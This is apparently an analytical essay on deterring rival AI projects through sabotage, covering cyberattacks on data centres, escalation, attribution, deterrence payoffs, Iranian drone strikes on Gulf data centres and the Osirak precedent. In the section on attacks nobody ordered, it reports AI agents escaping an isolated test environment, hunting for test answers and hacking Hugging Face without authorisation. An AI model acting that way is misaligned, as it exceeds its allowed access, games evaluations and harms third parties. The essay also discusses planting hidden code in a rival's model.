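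A defending state must also take feasible steps to protect its civilians from attacks, which may include keeping military computing apart from civilian services. South Korea built a separate data centre for its armed forces, and according to Just Security, a North Korean attack on it in 2017 did not affect civilian data. Amazon supplies the Pentagon with self-contained units that can work apart from its commercial cloud. Moffet and Travers compare a shared data centre to a munitions factory in a residential area, and want states to physically separate military and civilian computing. Israel, however, has argued that commercial clouds give it computing power that government facilities cannot match. A state that moved its most advanced AI into dedicated buildings would make civilians safer in a war, but would also show its rivals more clearly which buildings to attack.

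## How discovery or use of an attack could escalate

A prepared attack could cause a crisis before anyone launched it. Suppose security staff at a leading American AI company find that Chinese hackers have had access to its largest data centre for a year, though nothing has broken. The American government would have to work out what the hackers wanted, and China would have to decide what to do with any access it had left. A different crisis would begin if the data centre suddenly stopped working. The American government would then have to decide whether this was an attack, whom to blame and how to respond.

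### When a developer finds an intruder

The American government would need to know whether the hackers were spying or preparing sabotage. In his 2016 book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, Ben Buchanan, a political scientist who later advised the Biden White House on AI, explained why this is hard to determine. A state that only wants warning of threats still has to break into foreign networks before a crisis, and it could also use that access to attack. The state that discovers the intrusion cannot tell the motive, so it prepares for the worst and breaks into more of its rival's networks, which alarms the rival in turn. Scholars had long described a similar spiral in conventional arms, but a state can build those on its own land, whereas it has to make these preparations inside its rival's networks.

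If the hackers' software includes a program that would do damage, it may settle whether they intended espionage or sabotage. If it doesn't, that proves little, because they could add one later. Volt Typhoon's targets indicated its likely purpose, but an AI laboratory has many secrets worth stealing, so an intrusion there could plausibly be for either. MAIM makes the two harder to tell apart, because it has states both spy on one another's laboratories and keep attacks ready.

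The government must then choose between watching the hackers and removing them. Watching might reveal their purpose and other intrusions, but it leaves the project exposed, and few officials would want to admit later that they had known about the hackers and let them stay. The closer the project is to an important result, the stronger the case for removing them at once.

Washington could go further and accuse China publicly, impose sanctions or break into Chinese data centres. It would be more likely to do so if it feared that other intruders remained, or if the two countries were already in a dispute over Taiwan. It might hold back because American agencies break into Chinese networks too, because an accusation might reveal how the staff caught the hackers, and because removing the hackers undoes much of the harm. In response to Volt Typhoon, the United States published warnings and, with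 a court's approval, cleared the group's malware from hundreds of American routers, but it did not treat the access as an armed attack.

China would meanwhile have to decide whether to use its remaining access before the Americans found it. Suppose it thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the project is a real recursion, and expects to know for certain in a month. Suppose also that it would gain 100 units from stopping a real recursion and lose 30 from attacking a harmless project. If the attack is sure to work, launching it immediately has an expected value of 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 30 = 9 units.

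If China waits, it will attack only if the recursion is real and it still has access. With a 90 per cent chance of keeping access for the month, waiting is worth 0.3 × 0.9 × 100 = 27 units. If an American search cuts that chance to 20 per cent, waiting is worth only 6 units, and an immediate attack looks better even though China has learned nothing new about the project.

The fear of reprisals can reverse this. If retaliation for any attack reduces China's payoff by another 5 units, attacking immediately is worth 4 units and waiting is worth 5.7. China would also feel less pressure to attack early if it had other accesses that the search was unlikely to find. Borghard and Lonergan describe cyberattacks as "use it and lose it", and think the prospect of losing an access can discourage early attacks. But they accept that the pressure to attack early may exist when the stakes are high.

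### When a data centre stops working

If a data centre stopped working, its engineers would probably look for a fault before their government suspected an attack, because they are used to frequent failures. If five sites failed within an hour, an accident would be much less plausible. Officials would also suspect an attack more quickly during a crisis, even though equipment fails just as often then.

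Finding the attacker may take a long time. The US government took about three and a half weeks to publicly blame North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, and nearly eight months to blame Russia for NotPetya. Attackers can also leave false clues. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained traces pointing to North Korea, but American prosecutors later charged officers of Russia's Unit 74455. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq, the Pentagon found intruders in its networks, and some officials suspected Iraq. The intruders were three teenagers, two in California and one in Israel.

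Borghard and Lonergan think such delays help to prevent escalation, because tempers cool and diplomats have time to work. But a government that thought it was losing a race to superintelligence might feel it could not wait. It could also guess the attacker from motive, since only a few states would have both the desire and the ability to stop the project. That guess could easily be wrong. Russia, for example, might sabotage an American laboratory and let China take the blame, which would set back both of the countries ahead of it. MAIM may be able to deter a developer without attribution, but a government needs to know who attacked it in order to retaliate against the right state.

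Once the victim state had decided who was responsible, it could repair the damage quietly, make a public accusation, impose sanctions, sabotage the attacker's own data centres or use physical force. A long and visible outage would make a mild response harder to defend at home. If the developer still had its checkpoints and could soon resume work, the government might prefer to repair the site rather than retaliate, because a wider conflict would put the project at greater risk.

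A victim that wanted to retaliate with its own cyberattack might not have access to a comparable target. This often prevents escalation, since the government has to wait or settle for something smaller. But Borghard and Lonergan warn that when the stakes are high, a government determined to retaliate may use missiles if it has no cyberattack ready.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

In July 2026 AI agents, programs in which a model works on a task largely by itself, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well several models could attack software. The agents escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet and searched for the answers to the test. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR, which evaluates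 AI models, counted roughly 700 agents attacking the company over six days.

Hugging Face worked out what had happened before it knew who was responsible. In its *Security incident disclosure* of 16 July, Hugging Face (2026) reported that an autonomous system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish, but did not know which model had powered it. Its staff used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own systems. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack the next day and announced this on 21 July, ten days after the agents first broke into Hugging Face's servers.

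In this case the developer responsible for the agents identified them and admitted responsibility. A laboratory in a rival country might have kept quiet, or might not have known. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed some of the agents' unauthorised activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not grasp its significance. If a minister asked a national laboratory whether it had attacked a foreign data centre, the laboratory could sincerely but wrongly deny it.

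The agents had also gained control of part of an application on another company's cloud service, which they could use for further attacks. A victim that traced an attack to that service could have blamed the wrong company. Investigators who thought only of states would also have started with the wrong suspects. People associate cyberattacks with states and hacker groups, not with a company, according to a remark quoted in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, from PBS.

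A government could correctly identify who attacked it and still misjudge whether the attack was deliberate. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports that AI systems from several laboratories have attacked outsiders, and that the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government, accidentally launched an attack while testing a model. A foreign country that traced such an attack to the institute could wrongly infer that Britain had meant to attack.

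Whether the developer is to blame is a separate question. In The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objects to the idea that the AI acted on its own, because people had decided to switch off some of the safeguards. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University considers the attack almost entirely self-directed. These views are compatible, because OpenAI chose the conditions that made the attack possible but nobody there told the agents to attack Hugging Face. A government attacked in this way could reasonably demand compensation for carelessness without treating the attack as a hostile act.

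A state could also order an attack on a rival's data centre and blame agents that had escaped from a test, and the incident makes that excuse more believable. A victim that wanted to avoid a confrontation might pretend to accept it. Having the excuse available could make the attack more tempting.

### Why cyberattacks have seldom led to wider conflict

The historical record is more reassuring than these scenarios. Erica Lonergan, formerly Erica Borghard, told the Atlantic Council that practitioners and academics have mostly assumed that cyber operations are dangerously escalatory, and that this view began to change only recently, largely because of academic research. Her 2019 article with Shawn Lonergan cites a survey of cyber incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2014, which found that rivals tended to respond only to the less serious incidents and that most responses were within one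 step of the original in severity.

Borghard and Lonergan found only two cases in which a state had responded to cyber operations with physical force. The United States used drones against Islamic State in 2015, and Israel bombed Hamas's cyber operatives in 2019. Neither opponent was a state or could escalate very far.

Their explanation rests partly on how hard it is to keep access and how much a government gives up by using it. They also stress that cyberattacks usually do limited and reversible damage. By 2019, no one had reportedly died as a direct result of one. Even a long blackout might kill fewer people than a limited conventional attack. Hurricane Sandy cut off power to more than 8.5 million people in 2012, and the extended outages caused about 50 deaths. This comparison is less useful for an attack on an AI project, because the victim would care mainly about its position in the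 race and could see an attack that killed nobody as disastrous.

Surveys suggest that the public also treats cyberattacks differently. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider describe an experiment in Good Authority, a political science publication, with almost 1,100 Americans recruited online. Each participant read about a cyberattack, an airstrike or a nuclear attack on critical infrastructure, with consequences of varying severity. When the attack killed thousands of Americans, 42 per cent would retaliate with airstrikes after a cyberattack, compared with 55 per cent after an airstrike and 62 per cent after a nuclear attack.

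Respondents were therefore more reluctant to retaliate for a cyberattack, even when it killed as many people, but two in five would still have bombed the attacker. Each percentage comes from far fewer than 1,100 people because the sample was divided among several scenarios. Presidents may also decide differently from the public.

Kreps and Schneider suggest that people may find a deadly cyberattack hard to imagine, or may doubt that anyone can identify the attacker. Another study of public support for retaliation, *Responding to Uncertainty*, emphasises the covertness of attacks. If people hold back from supporting retaliation because they are unsure who attacked, much of that restraint would disappear when a state sabotaged a data centre openly, as MAIM envisages after covert sabotage has failed.

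The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes a separate experiment with 800 people recruited online. About 52 per cent chose to de-escalate, 30 per cent preferred minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 per cent wanted offensive cyber operations. These results fit the historical record, though answering a survey is very different from governing a country that has just lost its best AI project.

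### Wargames about nuclear command

The best experimental evidence on higher-stakes crises comes from *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), which reports a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear power in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up a revolt in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded and considered being the first to use nuclear weapons.

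The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. Teams in the first group had a cyberattack that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for a time. Teams in the second learned that the neighbour had such an attack against them. In the third group both of these conditions applied, and in the fourth neither did.

| Team's situation | Nuclear alert in the opening scenario | Used its cyberattack in the second scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
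|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Cyberattack and weakness | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

The teams with only the weakness were rather cautious, partly because they doubted that their own weapons would work. Many researchers had expected a state that feared for its nuclear command to strike early. The teams with a cyberattack were bolder. Of the 43 teams that planned to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces in the second scenario, 20 relied on the cyberattack, 19 combined it with other attacks, and four planned to use only other attacks. Players often called the cyberattack less escalatory than the alternatives. Just over 30 per cent of the teams that had no cyberattack included one in their plans anyway.

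Teams' own vulnerability restrained them only while the crisis was fairly mild. In the opening scenario, 45 per cent of teams that had the cyberattack but not the vulnerability used it, compared with about half that proportion of teams that had both. In the second scenario, the vulnerability no longer restrained them. This casts doubt on MAIM, which relies on mutual vulnerability to restrain states when they think their survival is at stake.

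Some teams responded to their weakness by letting lower-level commanders launch nuclear weapons, or by automating the decision. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if an attack on its command system succeeded. The team meant this to deter the neighbour, but under such orders a cyberattack could start a nuclear war without any decision by the leadership.

The researchers deliberately exaggerated the power of cyberattacks, telling teams that the attack was very likely to work although they thought such an effective attack improbable in reality. The teams also did not play against a live opponent, so the results cover each side's own choices but not how the two sides would react to each other. The simulated target was nuclear command, which differs from an AI project. Players' confidence in an untested weapon is probably the most directly applicable finding, because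 a president would also have to rely on a cyberattack that nobody had tested on the real data centre.

### Whether the record applies to an AI project

Most disputes in the historical record involved states that had limited aims and chose their operations accordingly. Borghard and Lonergan make an explicit exception for cases in which the stakes are high and at least one side wants to escalate. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* notes that two nuclear-armed peers have never used cyber operations against each other in a military crisis, and therefore warns policymakers not to count on cyberattacks to get them out of such a crisis. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber escalation* (2019), however, drew more hopeful conclusions from simulations and surveys.

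A bid for superintelligence closely fits the exception. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race to AGI. A government that expected its rival to gain complete dominance would not see an attack on a data centre as just another hack in a long exchange.

The record of past cyberattacks also mainly covers how victims respond, whereas under MAIM the attacker may be more likely to escalate. If the victim restores its data centre in a week, it can carry on and hope to win the race. The attacker then has less time to stop the project and fewer ways into its networks, and must give up, try again or use missiles. The restraint of past victims is poor evidence about which of these the attacker would choose.

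AI could also shorten the pauses that have helped to contain earlier disputes. A command that could regain access to its targets in days would not have to wait months before attacking again. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) predicts that AI agents will intensify competition between states, because attacks will need less labour and some damaging ones will become easier. It also predicts that states will still want to avoid undue escalation. Just Security warns that such agents could speed up operations that states have usually kept below the threshold of serious escalation.

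A data centre that also serves the armed forces would be especially dangerous to attack. James Acton's *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020) explains how a nuclear power could wrongly conclude that its nuclear forces were under attack, either because it mistook spying for an attack or because malware spread by accident from other systems to nuclear ones. If an American data centre that ran both AI research and military communications went offline during a crisis, it would raise the risk of this kind of mistake. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) concludes that highly centralised command systems can encourage deliberate escalation, while entangled and complex ones make accidental escalation more likely.

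Some evidence still points to restraint when the stakes are very high. Only 9 per cent of the wargame teams used nuclear weapons in the second scenario, although an enemy had invaded and was threatening to use its own, so a nuclear war over a sabotaged data centre seems unlikely. A longer exchange of sabotage that ends in missile strikes seems much more plausible.

### Safeguards

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree in advance on how sabotage would escalate. A declared sequence of steps could reassure a victim that a cyberattack on one data centre was not the start of a war. It could also give the victim a chance to stop its AI project before the attacker took the next step. RUSI's *Rethinking cyber deterrence in a multipolar world* likewise recommends credible signals about red lines, balanced with some ambiguity.

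But the two governments may understand the ladder differently. Herman Kahn, the American strategist who made the idea famous, acknowledged that his ladder probably reflected a Western approach, as Borghard and Lonergan point out. China and the United States already disagree about whether merely breaking into a network violates sovereignty. Lawfare's *Managing Escalation Under Layered Cyber Deterrence* describes escalation as a form of bargaining in which one side tries to show its resolve. If a cyberattack failed, an attacker that had announced its next step might feel obliged to take it, if only to keep its threats believable.

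Building large AI data centres far from cities would help mainly if a dispute escalated to missile strikes. A strike would then kill fewer civilians, so the victim's government would face less pressure to retaliate, but an attacker might also find the strike easier to order. Running AI research and military communications on separate machines would do more to prevent the mistakes Acton describes, wherever the data centre was.

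Governments already have some experience communicating about cyber incidents. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed that their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange messages about missiles and arms control, would also handle messages about cyber incidents. The Obama administration used this channel in October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the presidential election. The message arrived, but it is unclear whether it affected Russia's actions.

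A channel also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after American aircraft shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Talks between the two countries about AI are also difficult because the governments and the laboratories distrust each other, according to the Hindustan Times. However, in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This principle addresses the automation risk seen in the wargame, but neither side can easily check whether the other complies.

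Communication would be most valuable after an attack by AI agents that had escaped human control. A quick warning from the country where they were running could help the victim stop them and might prevent retaliation. A claim that the agents had escaped would not be very convincing by itself, since a state that had ordered the attack would say the same. To prove that nobody had directed them, the government might have to hand over the agents' instructions and records, which could reveal a lot about its most advanced AI.

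## Whether the threat deters or provokes

A government threatened with sabotage can give up its AI project, go ahead and risk the attack, or make the project harder to attack. Its choice depends on how reliably the sabotage would work and on what it would lose by stopping.

### The rival's calculation

Suppose a government is considering an AI project that would certainly succeed if nobody interfered. Success is worth 100 units to it, the attempt uses up 10, and stopping loses it nothing. A rival's sabotage would work 80 per cent of the time. Going ahead is then worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 units, so the government has reason to try even though it will probably fail.

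Suppose an AI project costs 10 units to attempt and is worth 100 if it succeeds. The threat would deter a government if sabotage worked more than 90 per cent of the time, because the attempt would then cost more than its expected return. Otherwise the saboteur has to add a further penalty, such as cutting off the government's supply of chips. If sabotage works 80 per cent of the time, the government can expect to gain 10 units from an attempt, so a penalty that follows every successful attack has to exceed 12.5 units (0.8 × 12.5 = 10). The penalty needed rises quickly with the value of the project, and would have to exceed 237.5 units if the project were worth 1,000.

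However, the government might lose 30 units by stopping if it fears that another state will win the race once it drops out. Going ahead is then 40 units better than stopping, and the penalty must exceed 50 to deter it. Sabotage alone could never deter this government, which would lose only the 10 units it put into the attempt even if failure were certain.

This assumes that a sabotaged project keeps enough people and equipment to stay in the race. If a successful attack also means that the other state wins, the victim loses 30 units either way, and a penalty of just over 20 is enough.

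| Situation | Sabotage alone deters if it works | Extra penalty needed if it works 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping costs nothing | Over 90% of the time | Over 12.5 |
| Stopping costs 30, but a sabotaged project stays in the race | Never | Over 50 |
| Stopping and being sabotaged both cost 30 | Over 92% of the time | Over 20 |

A state can therefore strengthen its threat by credibly halting its own project too. The other government then no longer fears losing the race, and the penalty needed to deter it falls from 50 units to 12.5. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably accept limits on its own in exchange for an American slowdown. He expects that the United States would escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead itself. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr likewise prefers mutual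 restraint and assurance to threats of preventive war.

### Whether stopping costs as much as being sabotaged

Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that even a credible threat of sabotage might not deter a state, because the state loses its AI programme whether it halts the work itself or a rival sabotages it. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as saying the two outcomes have "essentially the same costs".

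In the first example, a government that stops neither gains nor loses, and one that suffers successful sabotage loses 10 units. The RAND objection is right that this difference is small, but a government would still not spend 10 units on an attempt that was sure to fail. The objection succeeds because sabotage is uncertain, and even a one-in-five chance of a very large prize can justify the expense. The 80 per cent estimate of sabotage succeeding may also be too high, given how well AI projects recover from interruptions.

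Abecassis similarly doubts that delay would deter a state that thinks it could win world dominance, or fears that someone else will. Suppose the government in the first example can keep trying, at a cost of 10 units each time. On average it needs five attempts to get past the sabotage, so it spends 50 units to gain 100. Being able to retry makes going ahead more attractive, unless the delays let another state finish first.

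His experience of two tabletop exercises about superintelligence supports the same conclusion. Players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both projects continued more slowly. He had not yet seen spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development in a game. He admits that the sample is limited, and players' choices partly reflect the organisers' assumptions about sabotage.

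Abecassis argues that to deter a determined state, the saboteur would probably have to threaten targets unrelated to the project. Strategists often consider such punishment less stable than denial and more likely to escalate. The penalties of 12.5 and 50 units in the examples look small, but a real saboteur would have to find a way to hurt a great power that much and be willing to use it.

Abecassis also acknowledges that governments dislike risk. In the first example, going ahead has a four in five chance of losing 10 units and a one in five chance of gaining 90. A government that gave losses more than 2.25 times the weight of equal gains would stop. But leaders who fear losing the race may accept risks they would normally refuse. Private companies do most of the work, so the project continues if the government does nothing. A leader would have to intervene to stop it, and could then be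 blamed if another country won.

Sabotage could also deter by making success less valuable. Delaney suggests that China might insert hidden malicious code into an American model, or merely claim that it had, so that the armed forces could not trust the model with sensitive work. If distrust cut the value of success from 100 units to 40, an attempt with a one-in-five chance of succeeding would lose 2 units on average. A false claim would take almost no resources to make. But the developer could search the model for the code or train a new model, and after a few false claims it might stop believing them.

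### Attribution and reliable retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence and find most of the important conditions missing. A country under nuclear attack would know who had fired the missiles and could be almost certain of being able to retaliate. An AI-assisted attacker could imitate another country's methods, and the victim might be unable to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM depends on neither attribution nor retaliation.

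The threat can deter a developer that could not identify its attacker, since the developer faces the same odds whoever the saboteur is. The saboteur does need to know whose project it is attacking, but that is usually much easier to find out. Anonymity may make the threat more credible, since a state that expects to escape blame has less reason to fear retaliation. But a developer that does not know who attacked it, or why, cannot tell what would make the attacks stop.

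The objection about reliability is harder to answer. A nuclear power can count on causing terrible damage, but a saboteur's victim may rebuild the data centre or move the training run elsewhere. The saboteur may also decide not to attack for fear of retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China would have to consider that risk before disabling an American project.

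If a government thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the saboteur will attack, and attacks work 80 per cent of the time, it expects sabotage to stop the project only 60 per cent of the time. Going ahead is then worth 30 units, rather than the 10 it would be worth if the attack were certain to be launched. Even if the attack were sure to work, the threat alone would not deter the government unless it was more than 90 per cent sure that the saboteur would attack. Delaney thinks Washington might well doubt a Chinese threat, because Beijing has not acted on many of its past "final warnings".

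### Steering a project away from the riskiest methods

Hendrycks and Khoja's better reply to these objections is that MAIM can be useful without stopping anyone from developing superintelligence. They want states to threaten projects that use especially dangerous methods, above all an intelligence recursion. A government that insisted on building superintelligence might then choose a safer method.

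Suppose the government can also develop AI more slowly, with people supervising the research. Nobody threatens to sabotage this method, but success is worth only 40 units because other states can keep up. Subtracting the cost of 10 units leaves 30. The government will prefer the slower method to a recursion if sabotage of the recursion works more than 60 per cent of the time. Persuading a government to give up required sabotage that works more than 90 per cent of the time, so much less reliable sabotage is enough to steer it towards another method.

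But for the threat to deter, the saboteur would have to leave the slower method alone. If mistaken attacks stopped that method more than half the time, its value would fall below the 10 units that the government could expect from a recursion under an 80 per cent threat, and the government would do better to attempt the recursion. Monitoring that cannot tell supervised research from a recursion would therefore undermine the threat as well as cause unnecessary attacks.

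Hendrycks and Khoja add that a government would have to divert resources from research to protect a threatened project, even if nobody attacked it. They also doubt that any state would pursue superintelligence at all costs once it expected rivals to respond so firmly. This prediction about leaders' judgement would be least reliable for a government that believed its survival depended on winning. But the more modest aim of making states choose slower methods is plausible. It would buy time, though those methods might still lead to superintelligence.

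### How threatened projects adapt

The chance of successful sabotage is fixed in these calculations, but a threatened government would try to lower it. Suppose it spends 15 units on better security, which cuts that chance from 80 per cent to 50. Going ahead is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 25 = 25 units, instead of 10 without the extra security. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that protection uses up resources, but in this case the threat leads the government to spend them on security that makes the project more likely to succeed.

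A developer could also spread its work over more sites. This might slow training for now, but Wildeford and Delaney expect advances in distributed training to make projects less dependent on particular buildings.

Secrecy would make it harder for a rival to choose a target and to know when to strike. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States conceals the state of its AI, strengthens its data centres and commits to massive retaliation. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than mutual sabotage without agreed red lines. The strategy would also preserve the possibility of a decisive American lead, which some in Washington may not want to give up. But a rival that could no longer see what the Americans were doing would probably assume the worst.

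Threats might bring the armed forces into AI projects that companies now run. Delaney expects the US government to take a more active role if China begins sabotaging American AI. The government could provide intelligence, guards and protected sites that a company could not easily obtain. But a laboratory under military guard looks more like a weapons programme, and a data centre that does military work is easier to justify as a target in wartime.

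The threat might also make developers hurry. Suppose a rival's sabotage has an 80 per cent chance of stopping a careful project that takes a year, but only a 60 per cent chance of stopping a rushed one that takes six months. Rushing then doubles the chance of success from 20 to 40 per cent, so if the prize is the same, it is the better bet. Developers might save the six months by cutting safety testing, which would increase the danger of losing control of the AI for everyone, including the state that made the threat.

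Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry that a government under threat might want AI systems that strongly favour its own side and keep rivals in check, and that this could encourage the systems to seek power. But they add that states would train AI to serve their own interests anyway, and that a slower race would leave more time for safety research. They could not determine whether deterrence would make AI safer or more dangerous overall.

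### The attacks on data centres in the Gulf

No government is publicly known to have threatened another's AI project with a cyberattack, so there is no direct evidence of how a developer would respond. In the nearest recent case, Iran attacked data centres in the Gulf with drones and threatened to attack more.

During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced one of the largest AI sites planned outside the United States, a campus in Abu Dhabi that would cover 10 square miles and draw 5 gigawatts of power. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the work with American partners. The project's $30 billion first phase, Stargate UAE, is to draw 1 gigawatt. In return for access to advanced American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States.

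On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. According to News Ghana (2026), this was the first time a country had deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime. The strikes started fires, and the water used to put them out did further damage. Banking apps and business services failed while Amazon helped customers move their data abroad.

On 31 March, Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened 18 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and G42. It accused American technology and AI companies of helping to find and track people for assassination, and told their employees to leave their workplaces. The deadline was 8 p.m. Tehran time the next day, which left the companies little time to do anything except evacuate.

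Iran hit Amazon's site in Bahrain again on 1 April, according to a person who spoke to the Financial Times. Iranian state media reported a strike on an Oracle data centre in Dubai the following day, but no independent source confirmed it. Later in April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed its supposed construction site on a map. The caption read "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". Two people familiar with the project later confirmed the location, near an air base that hosts American troops, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

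In September, long after the fires, The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reported that more than 130 computing services remained disrupted at Amazon's Abu Dhabi site and 140 in Bahrain. Amazon had restored five at each. Tangermann (2026), in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*, quotes Amazon's statement of 15 September that it was "unable to restore access" to resources and data at the damaged sites. The headline goes further than the statement, which did not say that all of the data was permanently lost, and some customers had copies elsewhere.

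The UAE responded by changing its plans. Four people told Reuters that the campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering underground sites and might put the most sensitive computing, such as the military's, inside mountains. The new design also included interceptors and jamming equipment against drones and missiles. The first phase was still due to go ahead, with some extra protection. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final decision or how much the changes would cost.

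The effect on investors is less clear. Officials had boasted that OpenAI would be the campus's first tenant and eventually take a fifth of its capacity. But The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had still not signed a lease and that the deal appeared to have stalled. OpenAI told Reuters it was making "good progress", and G42 said work was going as planned. The war may have caused the delay, but commercial leases stall for many reasons. In August Amazon and Microsoft each said they would still open data centres in Saudi Arabia by the end of the year.

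Doug Madory, an internet analyst, compared data centres to ships in the Strait of Hormuz: "if you hit two, you scare the others off". The evidence so far only partly supports this. Iran made the Gulf less attractive to investors, but most of the known projects continued. The clearest result was that the UAE planned to disperse and bury its data centres, which would make them harder to attack in future.

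### What drone strikes can show about cyber threats

Iran's threats were probably more convincing than a cyber command's would be, yet companies did not abandon the Gulf. Iran could attack the same Bahrain site twice because firing one drone did not stop the next from working, but a cyber command that demonstrates an attack may lose the access it used. Everyone could also see the fires in the Gulf, while a developer might doubt that a rival's hidden cyberattack existed.

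The comparison may also exaggerate what threats can achieve. A company that leaves the Gulf gives up relatively little because it can build in Texas or Norway, but a government that thinks superintelligence will decide its future has no such alternative. Iran also launched more than 2,800 drones and missiles towards the UAE during the war, so investors who hesitated may have been worried about the war in general. There is no good way to measure how much the threats to data centres added.

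The methods of protection also differ. Concrete and air defences would do almost nothing against an intruder already in the network, so a developer facing a cyber threat would spend its money on separating systems, searching for intruders and keeping better backups. Dispersal can help against both physical attacks and cyberattacks.

The Gulf case is most useful as evidence of how countries adapt. After attacks by a country with no advanced AI programme of its own, the UAE went from a single huge campus to plans for scattered, partly underground sites in only about six months. A great power would probably do at least as much to protect a project it considered vital.

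### Osirak and Iraq's secret programme

Israel's 1981 airstrike on the Osirak reactor offers a longer record of how a government behaves after losing an important facility. Supporters of the strike said it delayed an Iraqi bomb by years, and in 2002 Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put the delay at up to 15 years. Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* that the strike caused little delay and may have made Saddam Hussein more determined to build a bomb.

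He argues partly from what the reactor could have produced. A plutonium bomb needs at least 5 kilograms, and estimates of the reactor's possible output ranged from the CIA's 1 kilogram a year to Israel's 8. Iraq would also have had to hide the work from international inspectors and from French technicians who were always on site. Workers would have had to move highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times to divert enough plutonium for one bomb. France could have cut off the fuel as soon as anyone noticed.

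After Osirak was destroyed, Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist detained since 1979, and told him to build a weapon in secret. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, partly so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the weapons work continued elsewhere. The KGB taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their buildings.

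Reiter thinks Jeremy Tamsett has made the best case for the other side. Tamsett argues that the strike forced Iraq to give up plutonium and enrich uranium instead, which was so difficult that it still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Reiter answers that Tamsett greatly overestimates what the reactor could produce, and that Iraq had not solved the problems of designing a weapon by 1991 anyway. By August 1990, Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000.

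Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which uses newer Iraqi sources, partly supports both sides. It concludes that the strike on the Osirak reactor triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower technical route. A decade later, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb. The official American investigation after the 2003 invasion similarly found that the strike, together with Iraq's failure to rebuild the reactor, compelled Iraq to pursue "a more clandestine uranium enrichment program" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited*, 2005).

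Fairly strong evidence suggests the strike drove Iraq's work into secrecy, but the evidence that it made the programme larger is weaker. Iraq was at war with Iran from 1980 to 1988, which gave Saddam another reason to want a bomb. He had also ordered one in December 1979, according to a memoir by an Iraqi scientist whose reliability others dispute. If that account is right, Braut-Hegghammer overstates how new the programme was.

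Israel had also tried covert sabotage before it sent aircraft. Reiter reports that in April 1979 Israeli agents used explosives to damage the reactor cores at a plant in France, and that they may have murdered engineers working for Iraq. The sabotage is closer to MAIM than the airstrike is, because it was an attempt to stop a programme quietly. It neither stopped the project nor persuaded Saddam to give it up.

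Iraq's experience is only a partial guide to AI. A short delay matters more in a close AI race, and a gigawatt data centre is harder to hide than a hall of centrifuges. But Iraq had to obtain much of its equipment abroad, whereas the United States and China can supply far more of their own. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that preventive strikes may halt a programme only temporarily, and that a state with advanced nuclear capabilities may be more dangerous afterwards. The attacker may also gain a false sense of security. Similarly, an advanced AI power whose known data centre had just failed could move its best researchers to a project its rivals did not know about.

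### Why the threat depends on vulnerable projects

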